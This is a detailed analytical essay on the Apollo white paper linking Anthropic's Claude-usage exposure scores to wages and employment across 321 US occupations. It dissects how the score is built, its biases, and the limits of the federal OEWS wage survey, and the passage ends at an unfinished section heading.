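# The Apollo paper on AI, wages and employment in US occupations

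## The Apollo paper: what it claims and how it came about

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been trying to measure how generative AI affects jobs and pay. Most early studies used descriptions of the work to estimate which occupations AI could affect, because records of how people used AI were scarce. A few companies have since published such records, including Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used Anthropic's data to compare pay and employment across 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. They concluded that AI was already holding down wages in the occupations where people use it most, but had not yet reduced employment in them.

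Torsten Slok is a partner and chief economist at Apollo Global Management, a large New York investment firm that lends to companies, buys stakes in them and manages retirement savings. He previously worked at Deutsche Bank, where, according to Lichtenberg's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), he was already known for a "Chart of the Day". At Apollo he writes the Daily Spark, a note that is usually one chart and a few sentences about it. Sania Edlich also works at Apollo, as an analyst according to IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's story on the paper.

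Edlich and Slok's paper is a white paper, a report that an organization publishes under its own name without sending it to an academic journal's referees. It carries an investment firm's usual legal notice that the views are the authors' own and that Apollo may hold investments that conflict with them. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it leaves readers to check them. They can do some of this with the appendix, which lists an exposure score, a wage change and an employment change for each occupation.

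### The headline claims

Edlich and Slok estimate that real wages in high-exposure occupations fell 6.7% relative to wages in other occupations from 2023 on, and they detect no change in employment. The estimated losses are largest among low earners, at 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% in service occupations, while the best-paid quarter had no statistically significant loss. They count 5.8 million workers in the affected occupations, about 3.7% of the US labor force, and estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year, which they call a conservative lower bound. They infer from the lower pay and steady employment that companies are taking the productivity gains from AI "through wage compression rather than workforce reduction."

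Two of these phrases can mislead. The 6.7% decline in "real wage growth" is a single gap measured over the whole period after ChatGPT's arrival, though it sounds like an annual rate. Its size depends largely on what level of exposure Edlich and Slok count as high. They use "wage compression" to mean slower pay growth without job cuts. Elsewhere in economics, the term means a narrowing of the difference between high and low pay, which is close to the opposite of what they report, since low earners lose most in their results.

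They also forecast that more occupations will become highly exposed as companies adopt AI more deeply, and they call the 5.8 million workers a "harbinger" of this. Even if the list of occupations stays the same, those occupations will employ 5.9 million workers by 2032, according to official employment projections.

### Occupations, exposure and the comparison

The US government sorts jobs with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which gives every occupation a six-digit code. Customer service representatives are 43-4051 and data entry keyers are 43-9021; the shared 43 marks both as office and administrative support work. Researchers can use the codes to combine data from different sources, such as wages from a federal survey and AI use from Anthropic. Edlich and Slok could match these data for 321 of roughly 800 occupations.

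A second government resource, the Labor Department's O*NET database, lists 20 to 30 tasks for an average occupation and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. For a customer service representative, answering a question about a bill would presumably rate near the top and tidying old files near the bottom.

AI exposure describes how far people could do an occupation's tasks with AI, or how far they already do. Experts or a model judge the first kind, theoretical exposure, from task descriptions. Researchers score the second kind, observed exposure, from records of use. If a chatbot could draft every letter a clerk sends, but the clerk's employer has never bought one, the clerk's job has high theoretical exposure and no observed exposure. Edlich and Slok chose observed exposure. The Anthropic score they use runs from 0 to 1 and comes from matching Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. Computer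 programmers have the highest score in the sample, 0.75, and registered nurses have 0.06. Edlich and Slok call an occupation high-exposure if it scores 0.5 or more, and only 11 of the 321 occupations do.

A real wage is a wage adjusted for changes in consumer prices. If someone's pay rises 3%, from $40,000 to $41,200, while prices rise 4%, their real wage falls by about 1%.

The paper compares how wages changed in more exposed and less exposed occupations, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Looking only at exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT would mix the effect of AI with everything else that happened to the economy in those years, above all inflation. Pay differences between exposed and unexposed occupations in a single year can't isolate that effect either, because many of them are older than AI chatbots; programmers, for example, already earned more than cashiers.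 Between 2022 and 2024, by Edlich and Slok's figures, the real wage of customer service representatives (score 0.70) rose 2.6%, while that of hotel desk clerks (score 0.17) rose 6.8%, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. The 6.7% is a gap of this kind, estimated over all 321 occupations and eleven years. Reading it as an effect of AI requires assuming that the two groups' pay would have changed at the same rate without AI.

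### Slok's view before the paper

For most of the first half of 2026, Slok had been telling readers that AI was not visible in the economic data. In Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, he recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He found no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins and earnings forecasts at large companies outside the biggest technology firms. The J-curve of the title is the possibility that the effects take time to appear, and Slok wrote that there might or might not be one. He guessed that AI would enhance labor in some sectors rather than replace it in all of them. Lichtenberg dates the remark about macroeconomic data to April, but Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data*,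 reported it on February 14, the day it came out.

Lichtenberg adds that from April Slok also invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper to produce can raise demand so much that the total work involved increases. Slok's notes then turned to jobs and became more emphatic. In *Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses*, dated May 29, Slok (2026) relied on weekly employment data from the payroll company ADP and argued that firms were busy hiring people to put AI in place. Burleigh (2026) covered the note for *Fortune* three days later, when employers from Block to Amazon were attributing smaller workforces to AI. On June 9 Apollo (2026) published Slok's "Where Is the AI Jobs Crisis?", which cited more than one job opening per unemployed worker and a gain of 172,000 jobs in May.

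The June 18 note, *Mistaking a Hiring Freeze for a Robot* (Slok, 2026), is the most interesting of these in hindsight. Unemployment among recent college graduates had risen above the rate for graduates in general, and many commentators blamed AI. Slok disagreed, arguing that the gap had been opening since early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and that the AI-exposed sectors where these graduates look for work are also the most sensitive to interest rates and trade uncertainty.

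Work on the paper was probably under way by then, since Edlich and Slok give June 23 as the date on which they consulted O*NET and the household survey data. On July 7 Apollo (2026) published the note that leads most directly into the paper, about the word "exposure". In *AI Exposure*, Slok (2026) lists five measures that researchers were using. One counts what people do with Claude, and another does the same for Microsoft's Copilot. The other three are theoretical, and they run systematically higher because they ignore whether anyone has adopted AI or finds it worth the cost. Slok complained that the measures differ most on the jobs that people most want to flag as at risk, "such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers." He argued that calling a job highly exposed conveys much less than it seems to unless the speaker says which measure they mean. He promised more on the question, with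 Edlich. About a week later he was still saying that "the experts can't agree", as quoted by Lichtenberg.

The paper came out on July 30, and Slok (2026) announced it in a short note the same day. Of the five competing measures, the paper uses Anthropic's. Telemarketers score 0.29 on it, writers and authors 0.25, and tax preparers 0.13, so all three of the supposedly at-risk jobs in Slok's July 7 note fall in the low-exposure group, while customer service representatives are in the high-exposure group.

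### What the paper revised

Lichtenberg covered the paper under the subheading "An economist changes his mind", which is about half right. Slok did not change his mind about employment. He had already claimed in May and June that there was no detectable effect, and the paper reports the same finding from occupation-level data.

Slok's position on pay is new. His February note did not list wages among the places where he had looked for AI's effects and failed to find them, so the paper does not directly contradict it. Still, a reader of his notes up to June would hardly have expected him to report a wage loss of $28 billion a year. The notes and the paper can both be right, because an effect that is large for some workers, such as customer service representatives, can be too small to see in national figures. If 3.7% of workers fall behind by 6.7%, and they earn roughly what other people earn,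 the national average wage changes by about a quarter of one percent, which is too little to notice in the monthly data.

Two other parts of Slok's earlier position fit less well with the July paper. In June, he attributed the troubles of graduates in AI-exposed sectors to interest rates and trade. In July, Edlich and Slok attributed the lagging pay of AI-exposed occupations to AI, conceding only that the aftermath of the pandemic may partly confound the result. Both explanations could be right, since they concern different groups and outcomes, but the caution of the June note also applies to the July paper. Edlich and Slok also write that companies capture the gains from AI, whereas in February Slok had seen no sign of AI in profit margins outside the largest technology firms.

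### Coverage and follow-ups

The press covered the paper at once. Lichtenberg's story in *Fortune* appeared on July 30, and Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) and Business Insider's report followed a day later. The Malaysian newspaper The Star published *AI isn't taking your job* (2026) on August 17, and Bloomberg interviewed Slok on August 22. More coverage followed in mid-September, first from CNBC, then from TechRadar on September 14 with Hale's *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage* (2026), and from Black Enterprise two days later with Michelle's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). CNBC also asked outside economists about the paper. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that such a small sample could support a persuasive conclusion, according to 凤凰网科技's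 *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), which relays the CNBC story in Chinese.

Neither author appears to have published a revised version of the paper or a reply to such doubts by early December 2026. Slok has kept writing about the subject, but mostly about the result on jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Apollo Economist Says AI Affecting Wages More Than Employment* (2026), he repeated the 6.7% figure in the Bloomberg interview, then said that the dominant effect so far had been a more dynamic economy, with new businesses forming at a record rate. The next day Apollo (2026) published his note on India and the Philippines, where many people work in call centers and back offices and unemployment was still falling slowly.

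On September 3 he called the paper's result "our core view" in a note published by Apollo (2026) and prompted by an August survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Among firms using AI, 34% of service companies and 22% of manufacturers were retraining staff, while 4% and 0%, respectively, reported layoffs. These figures concern employment and provide no evidence for the claim about wages.

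Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* returned to the question of profits in October and put the financial return from AI at zero for companies outside technology. On October 26, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that the claim had "rocked Wall Street". That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper on wages and employment, in which employers are already keeping the gains. The $28 billion may be spread over too many employers to show in their margins, or much of it may have gone to technology firms. Slok does not seem to address this conflict in his published notes.

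The emphasis had moved further by November 15, when Slok wrote in *The Daily Spark* that "the job-creating effect of AI is far bigger than the labor displacement effect," citing the rise in entrepreneurship and the hiring plans of firms that use AI. In the July paper, Edlich and Slok had estimated a relative fall of about 6% in employment in high-exposure occupations. This was nearly as large as their estimate for wages but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so Slok's confidence in November must have had a basis other than that paper.

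## How the exposure score is made from Claude conversations

The exposure score in the Apollo paper comes from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report that Anthropic published on March 5. Massenkoff and McCrory built the score to test whether unemployment had risen in the jobs where people use Claude most, and found no clear increase. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, could in theory speed up many tasks. They wanted to count only the tasks for which people had begun to use an LLM at work, and to give more weight to those where the AI did the whole task.

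Edlich and Slok built the score from O*NET's task lists, records of Claude use from August and November 2025, and ratings of which tasks an LLM could speed up. The ratings are theoretical, even though Edlich and Slok present the score as the alternative to theoretical measures.

### From a conversation to an occupation

First, a classifier called Clio compares each conversation with O*NET's task descriptions and picks the closest one, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). Massenkoff and McCrory kept the work-related conversations and also included traffic from Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Where several O*NET tasks meant nearly the same thing, they split the count among them.

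They then scored each task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give the formula, which in words is:

task score = enough use (0 or 1) × feasible (0 or 1) × automation factor (0.5 to 1)

A task has "enough use" if it has at least 100 work-related records, or about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies roughly four million records in total. A task with fewer than 100 records scores zero.

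The feasibility ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who used human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether an LLM could halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They rated a task 1 if an LLM could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count every task rated 0.5 or 1 as feasible and treat the two ratings alike.

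The automation factor depends on how people use Claude. A task they hand over completely gets full weight, and one they work through with Claude's help gets half. A task done both ways gets a weight in between.

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate those shares.

Data entry keyers, for example, score 0.67. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the occupation's main task, reading source documents and entering the data, "sees significant automation." In the rows below, the other tasks and all the figures except the total are invented to show the arithmetic.

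| Task | Share of time | 100 records? | Feasible? | Automation factor | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and entering data | 60% | yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Checking entries against the source | 20% | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Keeping a log of finished work | 10% | no | yes | none | 0 |
| Storing paper documents | 10% | no | no | none | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 0.67 |

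If people entered the data with Claude's help instead of handing the task over to Claude, the first row would add only 0.30, and the occupation's score would drop to 0.40. Storing paper would stay at zero even if thousands of conversations matched it, because the raters judged the task infeasible.

The formula weights tasks by estimated time, not importance, and counts assisted use only half. An occupation would therefore score exactly 0.5 if its workers used Claude as an assistant for every task, or if Claude did half the work alone and nobody used it for the rest. Edlich and Slok instead say that a score of 0.5 means people have been observed doing at least half of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, with AI assistance.

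Once a task reaches 100 records, the number of records no longer affects its score. A task with 100 records and one with 100,000 get the same score if people automate them to the same degree. The score therefore measures how much of an occupation's work Claude is known to do for someone, but not how many of the occupation's workers use Claude.

*Which work tasks does AI penetrate?*, an unsigned web tally of Anthropic's task file, found that only 1,354 of the 17,998 tasks (7.5%) score above zero, and that those average 0.89. The formula would leave a gap between zero and 0.5 whatever people did, because a task that passes both tests starts at 0.5. The gap therefore isn't evidence for the tally's conclusion that AI either takes over a type of task or leaves it alone.

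### How much of the score is usage

Massenkoff and McCrory, who created the exposure score, say it "combines theoretical LLM capability and real-world usage data." Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, which compares AI exposure with working conditions, calls it a hybrid and adds that it "is not simply observed adoption." Edlich and Slok, however, describe their data as "actual Claude interaction logs" and contrast them with "constructed or theoretical exposure scores."

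The theoretical part matters less in practice than this suggests. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated infeasible account for 3% of Claude usage, so the feasibility test excludes little of that usage. In a test sample of 3,391 tasks, Mouchel and colleagues found 1,863 that passed, but only 257 of those, about one in seven, had a positive score. The rest scored zero for lack of use. Among the tasks that passed, the Eloundou rating barely predicted which ones people used Claude for. It ranked a used task above an unused one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score therefore depends mostly on recorded use, and Edlich and Slok are largely right to treat it as usage-based, though they should have mentioned the feasibility test.

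The filter could matter more as models improve. The ratings are based on an early-2023 LLM that could process at most 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. A task that was infeasible then still scores zero, even if Claude now does it routinely.

The time shares are also estimates, and less reliable ones. According to *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), 37% of actuaries' tasks are highly exposed in theory, but those tasks take up 89% of their time. Its time estimates explain only about 24% of the variation in an earlier set that researchers got by prompting a language model directly, as Massenkoff and McCrory did. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternatives to their choices and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This is more reassuring for a study that uses the ranking than for the Apollo paper, which splits occupations at a fixed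 score, with information security analysts just below the line at 0.49 and statistical assistants just above it at 0.51.

### Four rival measures

Edlich and Slok compare the Anthropic score with four others. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked the abilities that an occupation requires, such as memory or hand-eye coordination, to ten areas of AI. Edlich and Slok say that Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) measured how closely the text of job descriptions and job advertisements resembles descriptions of AI skills. The third measure is the Eloundou rating itself, averaged over each occupation's tasks. The fourth, by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, is also based on usage. It scores how applicable AI is to each occupation, using about 200,000 Copilot conversations sampled in September 2024.

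| Measure | Evidence | Average score | Correlation with Anthropic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude use, filtered for feasibility | 0.17 | |
| Felten | Abilities linked to areas of AI | own scale | 0.55 |
| Eisfeldt | Text of job descriptions and advertisements | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Eloundou | Ratings of each task | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Tomlinson | Copilot use | 0.16 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 1 means that two measures line up perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The Anthropic score has correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 with the other measures, so it shares between 30% and 42% of its variation with each of them. As expected, the correlation is highest with the Eloundou measure, because the Eloundou ratings are one of the score's inputs.

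The Copilot measure correlates at 0.66 to 0.71 with the three theoretical measures but at only 0.55 with Anthropic's. This is surprising because the Copilot and Anthropic measures are both based on usage, so they should agree with each other best if observed use is distinct from theoretical exposure. Possible reasons include the two companies' different customers and scoring methods, and the gap of about a year between the samples. Whatever the reason, "observed exposure" depends heavily on which company's product the researchers observed.

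The averages in the table understate how far observed scores fall below theoretical ones, because the Anthropic average covers only the 321 occupations in the Apollo sample, while the others cover up to 798. Across all 756 occupations in Anthropic's file, the average is 0.077, according to another unsigned tally, *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*. In computing and mathematical occupations, Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%.

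Edlich and Slok blame the cost of using AI, which is probably part of the reason. Massenkoff and McCrory list other obstacles, including legal restrictions, the need for special software and the need for a person to check the result. One of their examples is authorizing drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rate as fully feasible but which Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do.

Much of the gap, however, comes from a convention about how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. Eloundou and colleagues give them half credit. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the results with other amounts. The number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 is 74.1 million with full credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 5.5 million with no credit, which counts only what a chatbot can do unaided. The last figure is close to the 5.8 million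 highly exposed workers in the Apollo paper, although it comes from a purely theoretical measure and probably covers a different set of occupations.

### Why only 321 occupations

The Apollo paper matches only 321 occupations between Anthropic's file and the federal wage survey. Each source covers around 800 occupations and they use the same SOC codes, so nearly all should match. Edlich and Slok say Anthropic leaves out occupations with few observations to protect privacy. They describe these occupations as "more niche and rare" and say no whole sector is missing as a result.

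It looks as though Edlich and Slok, or the file they used, dropped the occupations with no recorded Claude use and treated them as missing. In the web tally of Anthropic's file, 411 of the 756 occupations score zero. That leaves 345 with a positive score, close to the 321 in the Apollo sample. If those 345 average 0.171, as the Apollo sample does, the average across all 756 should be 0.078, and the tally gives 0.077. The lowest score in the list at the end of the Apollo paper is 0.02, though a summary table gives the minimum as 0.000, which may be a very small score rounded down.

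Massenkoff and McCrory name cooks, bartenders and dishwashers among the occupations with zero exposure, and calculate that 30% of workers are in such occupations. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts the share of workers in jobs with zero measured exposure at 40%. Food preparation and serving accounts for 8.8% of US employment, but the Apollo list includes only restaurant hosts and first-line supervisors from that group. Waiters and childcare workers, whom Edlich and Slok mention as examples of service workers, are not in the list.

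The Apollo paper compares 11 heavily exposed occupations with about 310 in which people use Claude at least a little. The comparison group therefore has few or no workers unaffected by AI. If AI also holds back pay in moderately exposed jobs, the comparison would understate AI's effect. But adding cooks and dishwashers to the comparison group could move the estimate in either direction, depending on what else happened to their pay after 2022.

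### Is the score a lower bound?

Edlich and Slok argue that the scores "should be interpreted as a conservative lower bound on realized adoption." This is reasonable because the data cover only one company's products and the threshold of 100 records excludes rare uses. People also use ChatGPT, Copilot and specialized tools; lawyers, for instance, often rely on services built for legal work. Edlich and Slok overstate slightly when they call Anthropic the only provider to have released usage data for research, since their own comparison includes a measure built from Microsoft's data. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also uses OpenAI data.

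The best evidence that the score misses a lot of AI use at the bottom of the scale comes from a survey. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher asked a nationally representative sample of workers what they use AI for. Edlich and Slok report from this survey that more than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but more than half of the occupations in Anthropic's file score zero.

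The same survey also shows why the score can be too high elsewhere. If a nurse asks a chatbot to polish an email, a classifier may file the conversation under editing, which O*NET lists as a task of other occupations. Bick and colleagues found that chat logs exaggerate generic tasks such as editing and programming in this way. Yin and Ogut cite some of the numbers:

- More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents," a task found in occupations that employ only 1.6% of workers.
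- The most common 5% of tasks make up 57% of AI use in chat logs, but 19% in the survey.
- The correlation between chat-based and survey-based measures is below 0.4.

Edlich and Slok also cite the survey, and infer from it that their scores understate AI's reach. That inference holds for the nurse, whose use is logged under another occupation, but the occupation that receives the misfiled conversations gets a score that is too high. This may have inflated computer programmers' score of 0.75, since programming is one of the two tasks that Bick and colleagues single out. Software developers, who do much of the same work, score only 0.29, perhaps because Clio tends to match coding conversations to the wording of the programmers' task list.

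The 100-record threshold can also raise a score. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the high score of customer service representatives to their main tasks appearing more often in API traffic, which comes from companies' own software. A modest number of companies with automated help desks could produce many times the 100 records needed. The formula then counts the task as covered for every customer service representative in the country, including those whose employers have never tried AI.

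Mouchel and colleagues make the narrower claim that use on one platform is a lower bound on where AI is applicable, which is sound if the classifier has matched the conversations correctly. Edlich and Slok's claim is about how far workers have adopted AI, and as a measure of adoption the score could be too low for some occupations and too high for others. Scores that are too low don't necessarily make the wage estimate conservative, because that depends on which occupations are misclassified as exposed or unexposed.

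### Changing the platform

Yin and Ogut posted a paper in May 2026 that tests how much the choice of platform matters. They note that Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. People in computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment, but their work accounts for 32% of conversations in the Claude app and 52% of those in the API, the enterprise channel. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

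They express the problem as an equation. For each occupation:

platform score = representation × true exposure + error

Representation is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. It is above 9 for computing occupations in the Claude app and about 0.08 for food preparation. Because the occupations with high true exposure are also overrepresented here, collecting more conversations from the same platform will not remove the distortion.

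To measure how the choice of exposure score affects the results, Yin and Ogut ran the same regression ten times and changed only the score. The regression is a difference-in-differences comparison, like the Apollo paper's. It used 13.1 million yearly records of workers in 553 occupations from 2015 to 2024, taken from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. The ten scores came from different releases and channels of Claude and from Copilot. Some were versions of Massenkoff and McCrory's score that Yin and Ogut rebuilt.

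All ten estimates for employment were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data from the Claude app and by 0.22 points with the latest data, although the workers and the method were the same. The wage estimates also differed among the ten scores by more than chance would explain.

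Yin and Ogut then rebuilt the combined score twice for each of three releases, once with conversations from the Claude app and once with enterprise traffic from the API. In all three releases, the app version gave a negative and statistically significant effect on employment, while the enterprise version gave a positive effect that was not statistically significant. They attribute the opposite results to differences in users, because both channels run on the same models and go through the same classifier. But companies' software sends much of the API traffic, so the channels also differ in what people use Claude for, and the comparison can't fully separate this from the difference in users. The published score that Edlich and Slok use mixes both channels.

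Yin and Ogut corrected each score by dividing it by the occupation's representation. This shrank the estimate for the combined Claude score by 93%, to a value indistinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate shrank by 42% and remained significant, which is consistent with Copilot's users resembling the workforce more closely. Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range that contains the true effect. The range contains it only if the remaining distortion, which comes from the mix of tasks people use AI for within an occupation, runs in the same direction as the one they corrected.

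This should be applied to the Apollo paper with caution, because the score Yin and Ogut rebuilt appears to differ from the published one. Their version places actuaries among the most exposed occupations, while the Apollo list gives actuaries 0.05. Yin and Ogut weight the Eloundou ratings by each occupation's share of conversations, so heavy use raises a score without limit, whereas in the published formula use stops counting after 100 records. The published score should therefore be less sensitive to overrepresentation, but still affected by it, since an occupation that is rare on the platform is less likely to reach 100 records.

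Yin and Ogut acknowledge that the correction would reduce a score made only of conversation shares to the size of the occupation. After they apply it to the combined score, the top occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all of them very large. Some of the 93% may reflect occupation size rather than the removal of a bias.

Despite these objections, estimates of AI's effect, including its effect on wages, can change a good deal depending on the source of the exposure score. Edlich and Slok had four other measures and could have checked whether their own result changed, but they report the wage estimate only for Anthropic's measure.

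### One date for eleven years

Edlich and Slok give each occupation a single score, based on Claude use in August and November 2025, and apply it to every year from 2015 to 2025. An occupation in which people took up AI only in 2025 counts as exposed from 2023 on, and one that employers automated early with another company's product may not count as exposed at all. If employers turned to AI in occupations whose pay was already lagging, a score from late 2025 would pick out those occupations and make the lag look like an effect of AI.

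Scores can also change quickly. Yin and Ogut compared the first and fifth releases of the Anthropic Economic Index, which use data from December 2024 and February 2026. The two rankings are similar overall, with a correlation of 0.85, but 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking in those fourteen months. Yin and Ogut think changes in who used Claude explain this better than improvements in the model do, and they point to the launch of Claude Code, a programming tool, during that period.

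Anthropic has calculated exposure in more than one way. In its January 2026 report on the Index, it accounted for how often Claude succeeds at a task and how important the task is to the job. On that measure, large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, both high-exposure occupations in the Apollo paper, were still within Claude's abilities. Anthropic's data repository also lists a March 24, 2026 release with conversations from newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The Apollo paper came out four months after that release, but its scores are based on the 2025 data.

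Researchers can now compare these measures with a government classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) on August 27, four weeks after the Apollo paper appeared. The bureau published the categories through its employment projections program, which also supplied the Apollo paper's projection for 2032.

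## The federal wage survey and the before-and-after comparison

Edlich and Slok use the Anthropic score to sort occupations into two groups. They then compare pay and employment figures from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers that the Bureau of Labor Statistics conducts with state agencies. No other US source regularly covers so many occupations, so they had little alternative for a study of 321. But the bureau designed the survey to describe jobs and pay at one point in time, and Edlich and Slok use it to measure change over eleven years.

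### Who takes part, and what counts as pay

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the survey contacts between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces each May and each November and asks for their employees' occupations and wage rates. About two-thirds respond. For every other workplace in the country, the bureau predicts staffing and pay from about ten similar workplaces that responded.

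Wages in OEWS include base pay, tips, commissions and production bonuses. They exclude overtime and other bonuses, so a cut to a financial analyst's year-end bonus would not appear in the data. For most occupations, the annual wage is the hourly wage times 2,080, the number of hours in a full-time year. If a company used AI to cut its customer service workers' hours from forty a week to thirty, OEWS would show no change in their annual wage. Measured employment would not change either, because OEWS counts part-time and full-time workers equally.

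The survey includes small firms, although Edlich and Slok write that it excludes them. The bureau sorts employers in state unemployment insurance records by size, then draws its sample from them. Large employers have a better chance of selection. Edlich and Slok also write that the survey covers only about 77 million of the country's 170 million workers. It does leave out the self-employed, owners of unincorporated businesses, household workers, unpaid family workers and most of farming.

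The second claim seems to come from confusing the sample with the workforce it represents. The workplaces in the May 2025 sample employed 84.7 million people, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at about 55% of national employment. The published estimates cover all national employment, roughly 154 million jobs. The 77 million figure may be a similar sample count.

Neither mistake affects the wage result much, because Edlich and Slok use the survey's wages as published. They take headcounts from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, because of the supposed gap in coverage. The CPS was a sensible choice anyway, since it includes the self-employed.

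### Three years of responses in every estimate

A single round of the survey is too small to give reliable figures for detailed occupations, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics pools six rounds, or three years of responses, in each annual estimate. Every year the two newest rounds replace the two oldest. The rounds have reference dates of May 12 and November 12, according to the survey history in the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so even the November 2022 round covers pay before the release.

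| Estimate | Rounds pooled | Rounds after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | November 2019 to May 2022 | 0 of 6 |
| May 2023 | November 2020 to May 2023 | 1 of 6 |
| May 2024 | November 2021 to May 2024 | 3 of 6 |
| May 2025 | November 2022 to May 2025 | 5 of 6 |

Edlich and Slok treat 2023, 2024 and 2025 as the period after ChatGPT. Nine of the 18 survey rounds used in the estimates for those years took place before ChatGPT was released.

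Before averaging old wages with new ones, the bureau raises the older wages to the level of the current May. Until 2020 it did this with the Employment Cost Index, an official measure of labor costs, and since 2021 it has used a statistical model fitted to the survey's own responses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, both methods assume that pay in a particular occupation, area and industry moves much like pay in a broader group of occupations and areas. Researchers studying AI and wages are looking for occupations where pay moves differently from pay in the broader group.

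If the pay of medical transcriptionists fell 6% behind that of similar occupations as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stayed there, the survey would understate the gap. Assuming that all rounds counted equally and the bureau updated older wages at the broader group's rate, the May 2023 estimate would show a gap of about 1%, the May 2024 estimate 3%, and the May 2025 estimate 5%. The average would be 3%, half the true gap. By the same arithmetic, a measured gap of 6.7% would imply a real one of about 13%, dating from the first months of ChatGPT. The survey would understate the gap less if the whole broader group fell behind together, because the bureau's updates to older wages would then include some of the fall.

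Pooling makes it harder to believe that AI alone produced the 6.7%, even though it might also seem to make the figure cautious. Pay changes from before ChatGPT, including the unusually fast rise in low wages after the pandemic, were still entering the estimates in 2023 and 2024. A comparison that splits the data at 2023 will therefore count some of those earlier changes as having happened after ChatGPT.

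### The bureau's warning about comparing years

The Bureau of Labor Statistics states that it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis." In its *Note to Reviewer*, the bureau calls the difficulty of comparing years a drawback of the three-year sample. It doesn't forbid such comparisons, and other economists make them, but it asks users to account for several breaks in the data.

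Two of these fall just before Edlich and Slok's dividing line. In May 2021 the bureau introduced its present method of predicting pay at workplaces that had not responded. In May 2022 it began using actual wages where it has them. Previously it had sorted the wages that private and local government employers reported into 12 intervals and assigned one value to everyone in an interval. Most of the paper's "before" years therefore use the old methods, and all of the "after" years use the new ones. The pandemic also lowered response rates for the 2020 and 2021 estimates.

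A new method that raised measured pay by 2% in every occupation wouldn't affect the comparison, but one that raised it by 1% for programmers and 3% for hotel clerks would make programmers appear to fall behind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has recalculated the 2015 to 2020 estimates with the newer prediction method and offers them for download in *OEWS MB3 Estimates*. Edlich and Slok don't mention these estimates, which would have removed the 2021 break, though probably not the one in 2022.

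Some of the wage changes in the paper's appendix are hard to believe. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows the real wage of broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys falling 52.1% and that of fashion designers rising 33.0%. It is more likely that the survey included a few very highly paid people in only one of the periods than that announcers' pay halved in two years. None of the 11 high-exposure occupations had a change this large. Their real wage changes over the same two years ranged from a fall of 6.1% to a rise of 3.2%.

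The use of OEWS for this purpose has also come up in market commentary. One item in Berger's (2026) *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* is headed "AI Exposure, Wage Growth and the Proper Usage of OEWS."

### New codes for old occupations

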